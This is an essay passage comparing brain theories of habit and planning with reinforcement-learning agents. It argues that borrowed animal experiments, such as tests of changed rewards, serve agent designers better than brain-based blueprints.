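*Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* predicts that ideas from the brain will lead to a breakthrough in algorithms that balance accuracy, computation and time. This prediction assumes that agents face limits similar to the brain's, which is only partly true.

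A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and hard thinking raises this by a few percent at most, so saving energy is probably not the main reason a person acts from habit in any one moment. Keramati and colleagues name time and working memory as limits on how far people plan. Machines that act in a changing world also run short of time, as Bailo's game-playing agent did. In a board game or a simulation, however, nothing changes while the agent plans, and a designer can use more processors to run a longer search. How much such an agent relies on its cache then depends largely on its computing budget, which the designer can raise just when the objective changes.

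Copying learned values between agents can reduce the total loss from relearning. An agent at the fork with a learning rate of 0.1 loses 2.75 in total before its cached value recovers. If 1,000 copies each relearn alone, they lose 2,750. If one relearns and the designer copies its values to the rest, the total loss is still 2.75. People cannot share a habit this way. But copying also spreads mistakes. Because the copies lack the variety of habits found among people, all 1,000 would turn left on the same day.

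Many designers also stop an agent from learning once they put it to use. Its cached values then stay the same however often outcomes are worse than predicted, so persistence that would fade in an animal can last until someone retrains the agent. But a designer who can find the stored value can change it directly from 1 to 0.25, which an experimenter cannot do in a rat.

### Tests instead of blueprints

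Even if brains and agents had the same two parts and the same limits, the arrangement in the brain would not predict how an agent behaves, because designers can connect a cache and a planner however they like. Brain theories are also too flexible to give designers much basis for prediction. For example, Watson and colleagues note that the arbiter in Miller's model can explain why long training sometimes fails to produce habits, so the model fits the evidence whether or not habits form.

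The case for borrowing experiments is much stronger. Van Seijen and colleagues based their test of changed rewards on animal research, and it revealed faults that the agents' ordinary scores had not shown. The test works whether or not an agent resembles a brain, because it measures only whether behavior follows the new reward.

Researchers can also run better versions of these experiments on artificial agents. Testing a rat without reward teaches it that pressing no longer brings a reward, which affects any later test of the same animal. With an agent, a researcher can switch learning off, use a fresh copy for each test, and repeat the test often enough that finding no difference is informative. The copies have identical training, which a group of rats does not, so one copy can be tested with the old reward and another with the new.

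Each account of the brain is still partly useful to designers in this more modest way. The competition account gives them a reason to run the planner alone and see whether the behavior changes, because the lesion results do not depend on what a habit stores. Its arbiters are less useful. Lee and colleagues' arbiter rates the cache by its errors in predicting reward, and a habit that stores only a record of repeated actions makes no such predictions.

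The cooperation account fits the overlap between model-free and model-based signals, since it already uses cached values inside planning. But if those values are not habits, evidence about rats' habits is of little use for understanding an outdated value network and more useful for understanding an outdated policy prior. The account of replay would need a similar correction, because replaying new rewards changes stored values but not a record of past actions.

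Of the results on the hierarchy account, the experiment with two sequences is the most useful for designing agents. It suggests measuring the choice of a sequence separately from the steps within it, since an agent can choose a sequence well and still take an old detour within it.
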